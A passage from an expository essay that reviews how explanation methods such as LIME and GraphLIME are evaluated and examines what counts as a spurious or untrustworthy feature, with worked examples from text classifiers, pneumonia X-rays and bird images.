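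Counting the predictions that depend on the planted features helps identify the better forest, but the experiment's conditions favour this method. The two forests came from the same algorithm and data and had equal validation accuracy, and the only thing certain to change between validation and test was the behaviour of the ten planted features. The count therefore comes close to measuring the likely cause of the gap in test accuracy. The user also recognised every planted feature on sight, whereas nobody could recognise "Posting" as a spurious feature before looking into where the newsgroup posts came from.

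Chance also affects which pairs are selected, and this lowers the explainers' scores. If two classifiers are both right 80% of the time and err independently, their accuracy on 400 reviews will differ by five points or more in about 8% of cases, just by chance. A team that keeps training until it finds such a gap will collect some of these pairs. No explanation can identify the better forest when neither is better, so even a perfect explainer would score below 100%.

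### Human subjects

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran experiments with people, which did not use a stability rule. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the two newsgroup classifiers, the original, which used the headers, and the one trained on cleaned posts. They saw the classifiers' six-word explanations side by side for six posts and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. A hundred people took part in each setting. They were good at picking the cleaned classifier with either explainer, but they did better with LIME than with greedy, and better when submodular pick chose the posts.

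The workers' choices were again scored against accuracy on the separate collection of web pages. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Most of those who explained their choice said that one classifier clearly used more meaningful words. They judged the reasons by looking at them, without having to calculate how many labels would flip.

The other experiment measured trust as an attitude. The team deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to answer "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. Then 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier called one husky in snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky.

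Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After LIME highlighted the parts of each picture that most affected the classifier's prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. There was no comparison group, so some of the change might come from asking the same questions twice, but that alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 12 to 25. In *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, van Busschbach (2023) rebuilt the classifier with other photographs and found that LIME again pointed to snow, though LIME's output depended heavily on the sampling settings.

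Here the explanation lowered people's trust, as it should have for this classifier. But *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate explanations, cites research in which people trusted predictions more readily when they came with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully.

### GraphLIME and the ten noisy features

Huang and colleagues extended the method to graph neural networks in 2020. They used two collections of linked publications, Cora (2,708 publications in seven classes) and PubMed (19,717 in three). They experimented with two types of network, GraphSAGE and GAT, which differ in how they combine a publication's words with those of its neighbours.

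Their explainer, GraphLIME, takes the publication in question and those within two links of it, records the network's predicted probabilities for all of them, and looks for features whose values vary with those probabilities, linearly or not. It does this without deleting words to see how the predictions change. A penalty removes features that are only weakly related to the predictions or that duplicate others.

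The first experiment tested whether explainers leave out useless features. After adding the ten noisy features and training a network, the team ran each explainer on 200 test predictions and counted how many of the ten appeared in each explanation. The count was usually close to 0 for GraphLIME and for GNNExplainer, an earlier method that identifies the links and features most informative about a prediction. For LIME it was mostly between 1 and 4. The random explainer did about the same as LIME, and the greedy explainer only slightly better.

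The random explainer's result is odd. If it drew ten features with equal probability from the 1,443 in the enlarged Cora lists, only about one explanation in 14 would include a noisy feature. An explanation would need about 144 features to average one noisy feature, but the team's trust experiment used only 10 to 25. The random explainer must have drawn from a much smaller pool, perhaps only the features present in each publication, so it is unclear how much noise chance alone should produce.

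Huang and colleagues count every noisy feature in an explanation as the explainer's mistake. That is right if the network ignores the ten noisy features, which they infer from how they made the features and from the network's accuracy. But a network can be right 80% of the time and still respond to a random column that happened to match the labels in training. A faithful explainer should report that column, yet it would score worse than an explainer that filtered the column out and so hid a fault in the network.

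Such filtering is quite possible because GraphLIME's penalty removes features that have a weak influence on the predictions. A stability test on the ten noisy features would have separated the two cases. If no label or probability had changed, the noisy features in LIME's lists would have been LIME's errors. Without that test, the experiment scores the explainers on the assumption that the networks ignore the noisy features, and provides no evidence that they do.

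### The trust experiments with graph networks

Huang and colleagues then repeated both simulated LIME experiments. In the first, they used the same oracle and labelled 30% of the features untrustworthy. For GraphLIME and LIME, the simulated user relied on a linear model to discount the untrustworthy features. For GNNExplainer, the greedy method and the random method, the user distrusted any prediction whose explanation included an untrustworthy feature. The table gives the average F1 over 100 rounds, in per cent, for ten-feature explanations.

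| Explainer | Cora, GraphSAGE | Cora, GAT | PubMed, GraphSAGE | PubMed, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.4 | 37.1 | 21.9 | 36.2 |
| Greedy | 71.7 | 72.9 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| GNNExplainer | 77.6 | 73.7 | 79.5 | 70.8 |
| LIME | 89.3 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 79.1 |
| GraphLIME | 95.3 | 96.1 | 92.5 | 92.1 |

GraphLIME's scores changed by only about one point when the team lengthened the explanations to 15, 20 or 25 features. LIME's fell from 79.1% to 71.3% for GAT on PubMed. As in the earlier work, these scores rate the explainers, and the paper does not report the share of predictions that stayed the same after the removal.

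The ranking also depends on the test. LIME was ahead of GNNExplainer in all four columns here, even though LIME often picked several noisy features and GNNExplainer almost never picked one. The stricter rule for GNNExplainer probably explains part of this. The random scores again don't fit the description of the method. A random draw of 25 features from a pool that is 30% untrustworthy will almost certainly include an untrustworthy one, so the user should trust practically nothing and F1 should be near zero. The reported F1 for GraphSAGE on Cora was 36%.

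In the model-choice experiment, the team added ten noisy features, marked them all untrustworthy from the start, and trained pairs of networks. Both networks in a pair had to have training and test accuracies above 70%, and their test accuracies had to differ by more than 5%. The rule was to choose the network whose explanations contained fewer noisy features. This is simpler than the rule in the LIME experiment because it only requires counting noisy features in explanations and does not require checking whether a prediction would flip.

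Over 200 rounds, GraphLIME found the better network more often than the other explainers, and it improved as the number of explained publications rose from 5 to 30. LIME and GNNExplainer were only slightly better than chance. LIME had been the best explainer in the original version of this experiment and had just scored between 79% and 91% against the stability oracle on the same kinds of network.

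Two changes to the design may partly explain this. Ribeiro and colleagues planted features that helped in training but not in the test, so a forest that used them was bound to do worse in the test. Huang and colleagues describe their features only as noise, and one network can do worse than another for many reasons unrelated to ten noisy inputs. They also did not require the two networks to perform equally well before the test. A developer might therefore have noticed the gap by measuring accuracy on labelled held-out publications, so the experiment doesn't establish that explanations add anything to that check.

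### A trust measure for healthcare explanations

By 2021, "trust" had become the name of a score given to explainers. ElShawi, Sherif and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability in healthcare*, compared six explainers (LIME, SHAP, Anchors, LORE, ILIME and MAPLE) on several healthcare datasets. They proposed judging explainers by similarity, bias detection, execution time and trust. Anchors had the highest trust score on every dataset.

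That result belongs to Anchors. It comes from a comparison of ways to explain the predictions of healthcare models, so a hospital could not use it to decide whether one of those models is safe. A measure called "trust" is also not necessarily the removal test, since it may not count flipped predictions.

The bias-detection measure involved human participants and produced different winners. SHAP and MAPLE best helped people detect bias, and Anchors did not lead. If "trust" means that an explanation lets people notice when a model is using something it shouldn't, then bias detection is closer to that meaning than the measure called "trust".

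The trust measure was an addition to earlier work. *Interpretability in healthcare a comparative study of local machine learning interpretability techniques* (Elshawi, Sherif and colleagues, 2019) had compared LIME, SHAP and Anchors on six aspects, including stability and bias detection but not trust. SHAP was the best of the three at detecting bias in that comparison too. "Stability" there describes the explanation method, so a high value would again be no evidence about whether a classifier's predictions are stable.

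### Where these measures stand in 2026

For a 2026 survey, Dembinsky and colleagues screened 866 publications in full, kept 362 that proposed a measure of explanation quality or a variant of one, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. One group covers checking explanations against models whose reasoning can be inspected, and its 12 publications include the 2016 LIME paper. This kind of check corresponds to the first experiment above, in which LIME had to find the ten words that a simple model used.

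The test most similar to the noisy-feature count inserts distracting phrases into a text and measures how often the inserted words appear in the explanation. Its group contains only two publications. By far the largest group, with 119, compares explanations with datasets for which the right explanation is supposedly known. In 50 of these, the researchers built the data artificially, sometimes by planting a trigger that decides the label. In the other 69, people marked the features they considered relevant. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that comparing explanations with human-marked features tests whether the explanations are plausible to people, because the model may have reached its answer in a different way.

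These figures count original proposals, so they don't show how often people use a measure today. A test with two publications may be in daily use, while the many authors behind one with 119 may each have used their own version only once. The survey does show that researchers still catalogue tests with inserted and planted features in 2026, and that they classify them under explanation quality.

The paper also separates the quality of a model from the quality of an explanation. It excludes four measures, one of them because its score reflected the combined performance of the model and the explainer rather than the explanation alone. The separation is harder to keep in practice because, as the paper notes, a person who sees an explanation that looks wrong can't confidently tell whether the explainer has failed or the model really does reason that way. The noisy features in LIME's explanations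 of the graph networks leave this doubt.

In 2026, Văduva and colleagues still used prediction stability in their work on fragile explanations, but only as the control measure.

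## Who decides which features are untrustworthy

The simulated users in the trust experiments knew which features to discount because the researchers had given them a list. Outside a simulation, someone has to decide what goes on that list. A tester who adds a random number to each input can avoid the problem, since hardly anyone thinks a random number should affect a diagnosis or a loan. Agreeing on which of the data's original features are untrustworthy is much harder.

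### Four criteria that disagree

When people say that a model should ignore a feature, they may mean any of four things:

- The feature is meaningless to a person.
- The feature is statistically independent of the label, so knowing it doesn't improve a guess about the label.
- The feature is not a cause of the label. Bell and Wang describe a popular view of causation on which a feature causes the label only if changing the feature would also change the label.
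- A rule forbids the model to use the feature.

The table applies the criteria to four features. The scanner mark is the metal token on the hospital X-rays. The word "fit" comes from *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024), which found that it predicts negative reviews of car products. "Yes" means the feature meets the criterion, so the model should ignore it.

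| Feature | Meaningless to a person | Independent of the label | Not a cause of the label | Forbidden by a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Scanner mark | Yes, to most people | No | Yes | Only if the hospital has such a rule |
| Postcode on a loan application | No | No | Disputed | Depends on the lender and the country |
| "fit" in a review of a car part | No | No | Depends on where the label comes from | No |

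The scanner mark predicts pneumonia because the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others. A tester who screened out only uninformative features would therefore keep the mark, even though it does not cause pneumonia.

Whether a postcode affects loan repayment depends on what counts as changing it. Retyping it on the form won't affect whether the applicant repays, but moving the applicant to a town with more jobs might. A lender may also forbid the use of postcodes for a reason unrelated to prediction. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) gives the American zip code as an example of a feature from which a model can reconstruct a person's race.

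The word "fit" turns up mostly in complaints, even though it sounds like praise, because buyers expect a part to fit and seldom mention it when it does. If the label is the reviewer's own star rating, disappointment caused both the rating and the word, so editing the word would not change the rating. If someone instead assigns the label after reading the review, the words do cause it.

The first three criteria give the same result only for the random number. This makes it convenient for a test but unlike the features people argue about.

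Machine-learning researchers also judge features without a formal definition. Very few of the first 65 papers that Bell and Wang analysed relied on a causal definition of "spurious". Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, would not hold for new data, would not be used by a human, or could harm someone if used. All four objections apply to the scanner mark, but perhaps only the last applies to a postcode that reliably predicts repayment.

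### Words that predict the label on their own

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, took the most sweeping position. They argued that in language understanding, every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it can also appear in a sarcastic review or after "not", and a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means that

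*p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature *x*ᵢ.

Gardner and colleagues are suspicious of words that carry information about the label. This is nearly the opposite of the independence criterion, under which a model should ignore words that carry no such information.

They also modelled how such correlations get into a dataset. Suppose the people collecting examples start from a balanced pool, but discard a negative example containing "amazing" with probability *r* and draw another. Among the examples they keep that contain "amazing", the share of positive ones is 1/(2 − *r*), or about 56% if *r* is 0.2. Collecting more data in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but does not bring the share back to 50%.

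To find these words, Gardner and colleagues calculate how far a word's observed share *p̂* lies from the balanced share *p*₀, in standard errors:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀)/√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

where *n* is the number of times the word occurs. They applied this to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Because they tested 28,000 words at once, they set a strict threshold, which works out at a *z* of about 5. In a task with two labels, a word that occurs 100 times would pass it only if 75% of its occurrences had the same label. A word that occurs 10,000 times would need just 52.5%. Very ordinary words can therefore count as suspect in a large dataset, and in SNLI the two with the highest *z* for the "neither" label were "for" and "to".

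If every word is untrustworthy, a stability test that removes untrustworthy words deletes the whole text. Gardner and colleagues instead gave trained models one-word inputs. For each label, they compared 50 words with a high *z* and 50 with a low one. On SNLI, the model gave the label a higher average probability for the high-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for "follows", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither". On RTE, a similar but much smaller dataset, the difference for "follows" was only 2.2 points. The models had evidently learned to rely on single words, but the team acknowledges that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same word in a sentence.

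Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept the premise but argue that it applies to more than single words. If context can overturn any single word, it can also overturn any pair of words, such as "very good" in "not very good", so pairs and longer phrases are spurious too. But a dataset balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text leaves a model nothing to learn. They add that people need default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is pleased, because most texts leave much of their context unstated, and that a model without such defaults would understand less.

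Gardner and colleagues concede part of this. They say that using "amazing" is useful if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately, and a mistake only if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Most people who want to know whether to trust a review classifier care about accurate classification, so they have no reason to list a word as untrustworthy just because it predicts the label on its own.

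### Changes that should not matter

Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the change to the input instead of from the statistics of the data. One of their examples is a sentiment classifier whose output changes when someone changes the gender of a sentence's subject. Let *Z* be the aspect that should not matter, here gender, and let *X*(*z*) be the text as it would have been if *Z* had had the value *z*. A model *f* is *counterfactually invariant* to *Z* if

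*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*)) for all values *z* and *z′*.

This definition is the closest thing to a formal basis for the stability test. If *Z* is a random number that the tester added, the tester can make the comparison in the definition by drawing another number and running the model again. A single changed prediction proves that the model is not invariant, but a run without changes supports invariance only for the inputs and numbers tried. The comparison is less exact for gender, because replacing "he" with "she" does not necessarily produce the text that the author would have written about a woman. Counterfactuals are therefore easiest to construct for nonsense features, which matter least.

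The definition doesn't help anyone choose *Z*. Veitch and colleagues informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something "that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", so the analyst has to make that judgement before applying the definition.

A more serious reply is that invariance can be the wrong goal even for a feature that is not a cause. For example, a model that predicts how bright the night is would lose a reliable clue and gain nothing by being invariant to the tides. Veitch and colleagues connect invariance with performance in new settings, but they show that the connection depends on whether the label causes the features or the reverse. To judge what a high stability score means, a tester therefore has to know something about how the data arose, as with "fit" and the star ratings.

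### Informative features and invariant labels

Gardner's and Veitch's criteria can give opposite answers about the same word. Eisenstein (2022), one of Veitch's co-authors, showed this in *Informativeness and Invariance* with a toy language. Each sentence has a subject, a verb phrase and an adjective, as in "the pizza was amazing", and the label is the sentiment.

In this language, reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. A number α between −1 and 1 sets the strength of the tendency, and the share of pizza sentences that are positive is (1 + α)/2. If α is 0.6, the share is 80%, so "pizza" is informative. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a given sentence does not change its sentiment, so the label is invariant to the subject. In a place where the tendency is reversed and α is −0.6, a classifier that labels every pizza sentence positive will be right about only 20% of them.

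The verb phrase and the adjective can each be independent of the label even though together they determine it. Suppose that four kinds of sentence are equally common: "is great" and "isn't disappointing", which are positive, and "is disappointing" and "isn't great", which are negative. "Great" and "isn't" then each occur in as many positive sentences as negative ones, so neither gives any information about the sentiment on its own, but changing either one reverses it. A model that ignored the verb phrase and the adjective because each is independent of the label could not do the task.

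The two properties can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Changing the feature leaves the correct label alone | Changing the feature can change the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Informative on its own | "pizza", where reviewers like pizza | "amazing" |
| Uninformative on its own | A random number | "isn't", in the balanced sentences |

Eisenstein recommends focusing on features like "pizza", which are informative even though the correct label is invariant to them. Using these features helps a model in training, but their correlation with the label can easily change elsewhere. The scanner mark and the newsgroup headers belong in the same cell of the table. A nonsense feature belongs in the cell below, because using it doesn't help in training. On this analysis, the nonsense-feature test is right to check for invariance, but it should check features that are informative in training.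 A better test would swap "pizza" for "sushi" in real reviews and count how often the predicted label changes.

To write such a test, someone must know that the sentiment does not depend on the dish. Eisenstein's main conclusion is that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject. He doubts that anyone can build a complete causal model of a language, and suggests partial ones, such as the assumption that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on which actors are in the film.

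Even a complete causal model might not settle every case. Many researchers consider it a fault when a model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction in tasks like SNLI, but Eisenstein's analysis of a toy language gives negation the same status as adjectives. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) offers a way to separate such words. A feature's *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different and the rest of the text stayed the same. Its *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would change that label to the one in question. "Not" can be necessary for a contradiction in one sentence without being sufficient to create one in most others.

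The paper treats features with low sufficiency as spurious, but acknowledges that the strict version of this definition may make every feature spurious, since context can change the effect of any word. If a tester running the removal test lists "not" as untrustworthy because it is rarely sufficient, then deletes it from "the food was not good", a sound classifier should change its answer, but the test would count that correct change against the original prediction.

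### Predictive words that look wrong

The strongest reply to Eisenstein is that knowledge of the subject may be unreliable. Qu and colleagues tested this with ordinary shoppers. They trained classifiers on 200,000 Amazon reviews in each of five product categories and looked for words that predicted one sentiment but seemed to suggest the other or neither. "Problems", for example, predicts positive reviews, where it appears in phrases like "no more problems". They kept only words whose removal made a classifier significantly less accurate.

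The 300 participants, who had all shopped online and written reviews, each saw four of these words. They said whether each word pointed to a positive or negative review, and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. One group of 50 relied only on intuition. They chose the right sentiment 50% of the time and got both answers right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Qu and colleagues deliberately chose confusing words, so these percentages don't measure how well people judge words in general. But these are the words a person would be most likely to remove as untrustworthy, and removing "fit" and "problems" would make the classifier less accurate. People who used the same kind of intuition to judge the newsgroup classifiers identified the headers correctly and usually preferred the better classifier.

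Other participants got help. Some saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, some saw example reviews or common phrases, and some saw the chart with either examples or phrases. The chart alone made people more accurate on both questions but no better at describing situations in which the word would express that sentiment, so they had accepted that the word was predictive without understanding why. People did best with the chart and either examples or phrases.

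The study's answer key is limited because Qu and colleagues counted "yes, the system should use this word" as correct if the word improved accuracy on other reviews from the same source. By that standard, "Posting" would also be a good feature for separating atheists from Christians, since it worked well on held-out newsgroup posts. A pie chart would have strongly supported using it, but the phrases around the word would have been more useful because they would have shown that it came from the header.

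One expert's list of untrustworthy features also can't be used in every domain. The word "minutes" predicts positive reviews of car products, where it describes a quick installation, but negative reviews of pet products, where it describes how soon the product broke.

### Desired, ambivalent and prohibited features

Lakkaraju and Bastani let users decide which features are untrustworthy. They divide features into *desired* ones, which users expect a model to use; *prohibited* ones, which users expect it to leave out; and *ambivalent* ones, which users are indifferent about. An acceptable model uses the desired features and none of the prohibited ones. This standard is fuller than that of a stability score, which has no equivalent of the desired list.

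They applied it to bail decisions, where an American judge decides whether a defendant can await trial at home. The data had 37 features for about 32,000 defendants. The "domain experts" were 47 law students, of whom 16 claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and 31 at least some familiarity. Race and gender were clearly the most prohibited features. Previous time in jail and previous failure to appear in court were the most desired.

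Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that the students should reject. It used race and gender but neither of the desired features, and was 83% accurate on held-out cases. They also produced three explanations of it, each a short set of if-then rules that matched the classifier's predictions on 97% to 99% of the held-out cases. In the main study, 41 of the students saw either the classifier's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

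| Rules the students saw | Race and gender included | Desired features included | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation with desired features only | No | Yes | 88% |

Students who saw the last explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier as those who saw its real rules. That multiple is imprecise because each group had only about ten people. Only one of the eleven students who saw the real rules (9.1%) trusted the classifier, and one more would have cut the multiple to about five. But the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to explain by chance, even in groups this small. All four groups judged the same classifier, so any prediction-stability score would have been the same for each, although their trust ranged from almost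 none to almost complete.

An explanation can leave out race and still match a classifier that uses race, because other features carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a simple case. Let *x*₁ be a desired feature and *x*₂ a prohibited one, and suppose the two are always equal. A classifier that outputs 1 when *x*₂ ≥ 0 and an explanation that outputs 1 when *x*₁ ≥ 0 will give the same result for every person, even though the explanation leaves out the only feature the classifier uses.

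A list of prohibited features is ambiguous when other features reveal the same information. A rule against using race may cover only the race column, or it may cover anything that reveals race. If a lender's model uses both race and postcode, deleting the race column might change few labels, because the postcode still pushes the prediction the same way. Whether the model passes then depends on which rule the lender meant, and only the lender or a regulator can decide that.

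### What a random list leaves out

For comparing explainers, it helps to draw the untrustworthy features at random, as the LIME experiments did with 25% of the features. This avoids these disputes and gives every prediction a definite right answer, because deleting the features either changes the label or doesn't. The researchers can also draw a new list for each of 100 runs, so nobody can design an explainer to suit one particular list.

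A random list of untrustworthy features has no connection with the features that models wrongly exploit. "Excellent" is as likely to be on it as "Tuesday". If "excellent" is on the list and removing it from a book review flips the classifier's label from positive to negative, the oracle counts the prediction as untrustworthy, even though the classifier used the kind of word it should use. A low stability score on a random list may therefore mean only that the reviews are short and each contains one or two telling words.

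Random lists also split up features that someone who recognized a header would delete together, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". If each word has a 25% chance of being on the list, all three will be on it only about 1.6% of the time. If any one of them is enough to keep the label at "atheism", nearly every random list will leave the prediction unchanged, and the oracle will mark it trustworthy.

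### When a meaningless addition carries information

A tester who avoids real features altogether still has to judge what is meaningless. For example, the presence of a web address can be evidence of spam even when the address itself is random. Suppose that 40% of spam messages and 10% of legitimate ones contain a web address, and that within each group the address is unrelated to the rest of the message. Finding an address multiplies the odds of spam by 0.4/0.1, or 4. Finding none multiplies them by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. Adding an address to a message that had none therefore multiplies the odds by six. This raises a spam probability of 0.40 (odds of 2:3) to 0.80 (odds of 4:1).

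When the tester adds an address made of random characters to a message, the filter's label changes from "not spam" to "spam". The test counts this as a fault, but the filter has responded correctly to its input, since most messages in this mail that contain an address are spam. Drawing the characters at random guarantees that the choice of address is uninformative, but the presence of an address may still help identify spam in ordinary mail.

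An addition that is nonsense for one task can be evidence for another. For the airline tweets, the classifiers had to judge sentiment, and a random address or handle has little to do with whether a passenger is pleased. If adding one changes the prediction, that change is much harder to defend than it would be in a task where the addition could be evidence.

A string can also carry information that no reader would see in it. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues changed words such as "the" into strings like "thexxxxx" in a way that was linked to the label. The altered word means nothing more to a person than the original, but a model trained on that data can use it to predict the label.

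For the spam filter, the tester can choose messages that already contain an address and replace it with another of the same form, so that only the characters change. The tester must still make a smaller judgement about whether the new characters suggest spam, because a string of random letters may look more like a spammer's throwaway domain than a newspaper's website. Measuring how often such addresses occur in real spam and legitimate mail could settle this, but it requires labelled messages, which the test was not supposed to need.

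## What an unchanged prediction shows

Suppose a tester adds random web addresses to 1,000 messages, and a spam filter gives 990 of them the same label as before. The score of 0.99 supports the conclusion that adding a random web address to a message like these rarely changes the filter's label at its current cut-off. This conclusion does not extend to other additions, other kinds of message or other cut-offs, and the score does not measure whether the 990 labels are correct.

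### A classifier that uses only the scanner mark

A pneumonia classifier could predict "pneumonia" if an X-ray has a particular scanner mark and "healthy" if it doesn't, regardless of how the lungs look. If the mark matched the label in 95% of cases in the training data, the classifier would be 95% accurate, including on held-out X-rays from the same source. At a new hospital where the mark matched the label in only 50% of cases, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

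A tester now overwrites a small patch of background in every image, well away from the mark, with random colours. The classifier's predictions stay the same at both hospitals because it uses only the mark, which the patch doesn't affect.

| | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 50% |
| Stability when the tester adds a random patch | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stability when the tester adds or erases the mark | 0.00 | 0.00 |

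The real study of pneumonia and scanner marks found a less extreme version of this. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Networks trained to recognise the hospital from the image were right more than 99.9% of the time for both systems.

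To test whether the difference in disease rates mattered, the team built training sets that had the same overall rate but split the cases differently between the two systems. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. When one system had about ten times the other's rate, the network's performance improved on the training hospitals' X-rays but not on Indiana's. Unlike the imaginary classifier, the original network had also learned something about the disease. Knowing the hospital doesn't help when all the patients come from the same one, yet the network's AUC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients.

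### Varying the suspected feature

The remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to change the suspected feature itself and leave the rest of the input alone. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a measure based on this, called the *spurious score*. The tester adds the feature to inputs that lack it and that the model does not already assign to the class the feature predicts. The score is the share of these inputs that move into that class. For the imaginary classifier, every X-ray labelled "healthy" becomes "pneumonia" once it has the mark, so the spurious score is 1.00. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every feature they tried.

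When a feature is hard to edit convincingly, a tester who has labelled cases can instead compare the model's accuracy in different subgroups. In 950 of 1,000 held-out X-rays from the training hospital, the mark matches the label, and the imaginary classifier gets all of these right. It gets the other 50 wrong. Its overall accuracy of 95% doesn't show that all the errors are in one subgroup.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports such a breakdown for Waterbirds, a standard collection of pictures of land birds and water birds. In 95% of the training pictures, the bird appears on its usual background. A network trained in the ordinary way correctly labelled 99.7% of land birds on land and 93.6% of water birds on water, but 77.8% of land birds on water and only 57.3% of water birds on land.

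A gap between subgroups doesn't prove that the background causes the errors, since the water birds photographed on land might be harder to recognise for another reason. The comparison also needs labels for the suspected feature. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that these labels are rarely available and that held-out data often contain very few exceptions to the correlation. If a model gets 60% of a subgroup of 25 X-rays right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about ±19 percentage points.

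### Inputs far from the decision boundary

A model can rely on the nonsense feature and still get a perfect score. Suppose a classifier computes 2*x* + 0.5*z*, where *x* is a real feature and *z* is a nonsense feature equal to 1 or −1, and labels the input "positive" if the total is above zero. At *x* = 1 the total is 2.5 or 1.5, so the label is "positive" whatever *z* is. At *x* = 0.1 the total is 0.7 or −0.3, so the label depends on *z*.

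Changing *z* can flip the label only if *x* lies between −0.25 and 0.25. If all of a tester's inputs lie outside that range, the classifier will get a stability score of 1.00. If the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a quarter of them lie inside the range, and switching *z* on every input gives the same classifier a score of 0.75.

The reliance on *z* is visible in the probabilities in both cases. If the classifier converts its total *t* to a probability with the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^−*t*), switching *z* from −1 to 1 raises the probability of "positive" from 0.82 to 0.92 at *x* = 1, and from 0.43 to 0.67 at *x* = 0.1. Each change multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. A tester who sees only labels should include inputs near the boundary, such as texts whose label changes after a small relevant edit.

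A stability score applies only to the cut-off at which it was measured. In this example, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the input at *x* = 1 count as a flip. Zech and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each group of test X-rays, low enough to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. A stability score measured at 0.5 would not apply to those cut-offs.

### A classifier that always gives the same answer

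A classifier that answers "no pneumonia" to every X-ray has a stability score of 1.00 for any change. Adding the scanner mark doesn't reveal this flaw, because the classifier's answer never changes.

Testers should therefore check accuracy as well as stability, but overall accuracy may not be enough. This classifier would correctly label 65.8% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 98.8% of the NIH ones, and the NIH figure is higher only because pneumonia was rarer in that data. Measuring accuracy separately for patients with and without pneumonia would reveal the problem, because the classifier finds none of the patients who have it.

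### Redundant features in a removal test

Removal tests can miss a feature that has a substitute. If either "Posting" or "Host" is enough to keep a newsgroup post's label at "atheism", deleting only one of them leaves the label unchanged, even though it depends on the two together.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to tests that delete features one after another, because the first feature deleted looks useless. Retraining the model without the feature doesn't solve the problem. A newsgroup classifier retrained without "Posting" may reach the same accuracy by using "Host". This shows that "Posting" was replaceable, but the original model may still have used it.

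It is better to delete related features together, such as the whole header. Trying every combination is rarely practical, because even 20 words have more than a million combinations. To group features sensibly, the tester needs to know something about where they came from. If the prediction flips after a group is deleted, the tester still can't tell which feature in the group mattered.

### Rare additions and fragile groups of inputs

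Suppose one in 1,000 random web addresses contains a string that always makes the filter label a message "not spam". If a tester adds one random address to each of 1,000 messages that the filter labels as spam, the expected stability score is 0.999, and there is a 37% chance that no label changes. But a spammer who discovers the string can put it in every message, and the stability score for that addition is zero.

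Random additions are a poor way to find such strings. In an experiment by Nguyen Tung and colleagues, inserting three words flipped the prediction for a positive Amazon review, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 167 billion possible trios. The researchers found the three words with LIME. They also built an automated attack that looks for words a classifier uses without good reason, and report that it was more effective than an existing attack tool and made fewer changes to the text. A simpler method is to keep every addition that causes a flip, try it on all the other inputs, and report the lowest score for any single addition alongside the average.

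The changed predictions can also be concentrated in one group of inputs. When Kumar blurred the 4,795 training pictures of birds, the predicted label changed for 462 of them, which gives an average stability of 0.90. It changed for only 7.3% of land birds on land and 3.5% of water birds on water, but for about 70% of birds on the wrong background. The predictions were therefore most stable for birds whose background indicated the right label.

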